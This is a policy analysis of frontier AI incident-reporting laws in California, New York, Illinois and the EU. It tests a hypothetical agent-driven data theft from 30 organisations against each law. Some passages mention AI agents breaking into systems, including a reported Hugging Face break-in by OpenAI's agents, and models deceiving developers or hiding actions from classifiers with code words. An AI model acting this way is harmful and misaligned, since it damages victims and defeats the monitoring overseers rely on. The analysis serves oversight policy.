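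| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" |
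| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to manage systemic risk |
| What they report | "Critical safety incidents" | The same | The same | "Serious incidents" |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
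| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York date comes from the insurance publisher IRMI, the Illinois dates from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the European dates from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

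The state laws require every developer above the computing threshold to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Even serious misuse of a model below the threshold doesn't have to be reported. That matters because none of the attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 cyber cases used its strongest models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold, so it probably covers more models.

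### A theft from 30 organisations

Suppose a customer uses an agent to break into 30 organisations and copy their data. Nobody is hurt, and the organisations lose $60 million between them. The state laws define a critical safety incident in four ways:

| Type of incident | Does the theft qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | No. The customer used an ordinary account, and nobody was hurt |
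| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No. This requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of the model "causing death or bodily injury" | No. The model did what the customer wanted, and nobody was hurt |
| A model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring | Almost certainly not. The customer did the deceiving |

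No report would therefore be due in California today, or in New York or Illinois once their laws take effect.

Larger losses might not have made the campaign reportable. To pass $1 billion, the 30 organisations would have to lose more than $33 million each on average, and the campaign would have to count as a "single incident". A cyberattack also qualifies as a catastrophic risk only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The laws don't define "meaningful". GTG-1002's operators briefly reviewed and approved the main steps of their attacks, and a developer could argue that this was enough supervision for the definition not to apply. On that reading, even a billion-dollar theft might not be reportable if a person directed the model.

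The deception category has no minimum level of harm, so its scope is the least certain. If the agent had answered in code words to hide the theft from a classifier, the developer would have to decide whether the model had deceived it or had only followed the customer's instructions. Even if the model had deceived it, the developer would have to report the episode only if it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

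In Europe, the developer would probably have to report the theft. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of several kinds of harm, according to the text quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and the theft could fit two of them. One is "serious harm to property", although it is debatable whether copying data harms property. The other is an infringement of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the theft of personal records might qualify, but the theft of engineering drawings probably would not.

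The code points more clearly towards reporting. It gives signatories five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes cyberattacks that their model directly or indirectly led to. But it states that the Act's definitions prevail over its own, so a reluctant developer could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to attacks that meet the Act's definition. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) doesn't resolve this, because it expressly leaves out the duty on general-purpose models. If the attack had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, a report would clearly be due, and the deadline would be two days.

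### Misuse by customers and failures of the model

The state definitions mainly cover models that escape control or deceive their developers. Developers usually have to report misuse by a customer only when it causes enormous harm. The narrow scope was partly deliberate. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

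The definition also works badly for failures of the model itself. Arnold and Llerena (2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*) applied it to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They found that the incident clearly fell outside three of the four categories because it lacked the required harm. The deception category was arguable, but they doubted that an incident with limited losses demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency-services official, later told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

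The theft from 30 organisations had far more victims than the incident involving OpenAI's agents, but only the OpenAI incident raised a serious question about deception. Lowering the harm thresholds would require developers to report more customer misuse, but legislators would also have to remove the condition about human oversight. Otherwise, developers might still not have to report attacks by people who closely supervise their agents.

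The European rules depend much less on who caused the harm, since "directly or indirectly" can cover a customer who misuses a model as well as a model that acts on its own. The code also requires more useful information than the states do, which require little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. Under the code, the initial report covers the start and end dates, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The final report adds the root cause, any safeguards that failed or were circumvented, and related patterns such as near misses. This is close to what other developers would need to improve their own tests.

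A five-day deadline is short for a distributed attack. Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 took ten days, so a developer in a similar position would have to file before it knew the campaign's full extent. The code lets developers note what they don't yet know. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The public would see little of what developers report, because the state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. State officials must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If customer misuse rarely qualifies as a reportable incident, those totals will include almost none of it.

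### Published tests and the Illinois audits

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The summary must include the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the developer took under its safety framework. A system card can satisfy the requirement. New York's rule is nearly identical, and Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

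None of the three laws explicitly requires a developer to publish the results of its safeguard tests, such as how often testers got past the safeguards or how many hours they worked. A developer would normally have to summarise such tests if they formed part of its risk assessment or if it had committed to them in its framework. But the assessments concern catastrophic risk, so tests of safeguards against ordinary data theft could fall outside the duty. Developers may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

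These laws mostly hold developers to their own promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could promise to do almost nothing and still comply. It also criticises SB 53 for lacking a systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises.

Illinois partly fills the second gap. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

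The auditor would not automatically have to examine misuse detection. The audit covers compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act, which deals with the safety framework and the reports on new models. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15. But Section 10 requires developers to follow their own framework, which must describe how they reduce catastrophic risks and identify critical safety incidents. If a developer commits in its framework to looking for attacks spread across accounts, the auditor should check that it does so. The auditor has no clear duty to ask whether the framework is adequate if the developer commits only to screening single sessions.

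The Act leaves some room to argue for a wider audit. Section 17 lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires audits of their "critical safety incident reporting" that are at least as strict as those in Illinois. This suggests that legislators thought their own audits covered incident reports. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, so a cautious auditor might check a sample of closed misuse cases to see whether the developer was right not to report them. Developers can remove the doubt by including cross-account detection in their frameworks, but they could then be fined if they fail to do it.

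### The federal position

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that, after the export controls on Anthropic's models, the result amounts to licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government tests safeguards or only capabilities.

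In early December, Congress had three major proposals before it, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though that liability might not cover a theft that a customer told the model to commit.

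Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring developers to report misuse. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes triggers for mandatory reports that involve models escaping or deceiving their developers. In the version of the bill it discusses, the government's emergency powers apply only to harm that the states call catastrophic, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Under those thresholds, the theft from 30 organisations would not trigger the powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency to be able to change which incidents developers must report, which would let it add customer misuse without waiting for Congress.

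### The case for mandatory misuse reports

Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting laws should produce the information governments need to judge a risk, instead of requiring proof of serious harm first. They also point out that companies that disclose voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Their example was an escape during testing, but both arguments also apply to customer misuse, where developers already differ greatly in what they publish.

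If developers reported to one agency, it could also detect campaigns that attackers had split across several developers' services, by matching a server address that appeared in more than one report. This would work only if the reports included such details and the agency had staff who could analyse them.

Chinese rules from 2023 impose a broader duty. Providers of generative AI that detect misuse must promptly stop generating the content, correct the problem and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). But the rules also cover illegal content, which in China includes political speech, so such a duty could easily become a means of surveillance.

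Privacy is the most serious objection to extending the duty in the United States. A report might name a penetration tester as a suspected criminal before anyone has checked the contract. Volume could also be a problem, since at one report per account, the 832 bans in Anthropic's study would have meant 16 reports a week from one developer. Victims often have to report data breaches under other laws, so some reports would duplicate theirs. But a victim may not know that the attacker used AI, or that 29 other organisations lost data in the same campaign.

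A reporting duty could also discourage developers from looking for misuse, because those that detect more of it would file more reports and look more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena propose addressing similar problems by setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies submit anonymous or combined reports. The European code instead requires signatories to check outside sources such as police reports, news coverage and incident databases, which makes it harder for them to defend themselves by saying they didn't know about misuse.

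Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. The European Commission does not consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing, but it isn't yet clear whether this will hold in practice, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Some companies may accept wider duties anyway. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

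The case for mandatory reports is strongest for confirmed break-ins. A reasonable rule would apply when a developer has good evidence that a customer used its model to enter an organisation's systems without permission. Requiring one report per campaign, rather than one per account, would keep the number of reports manageable. The developer could send a short notice within 72 hours and a full report after the investigation, naming the customer only if the authorities obtained the name through the usual legal process. For failed attempts and preparation, quarterly totals would be enough.
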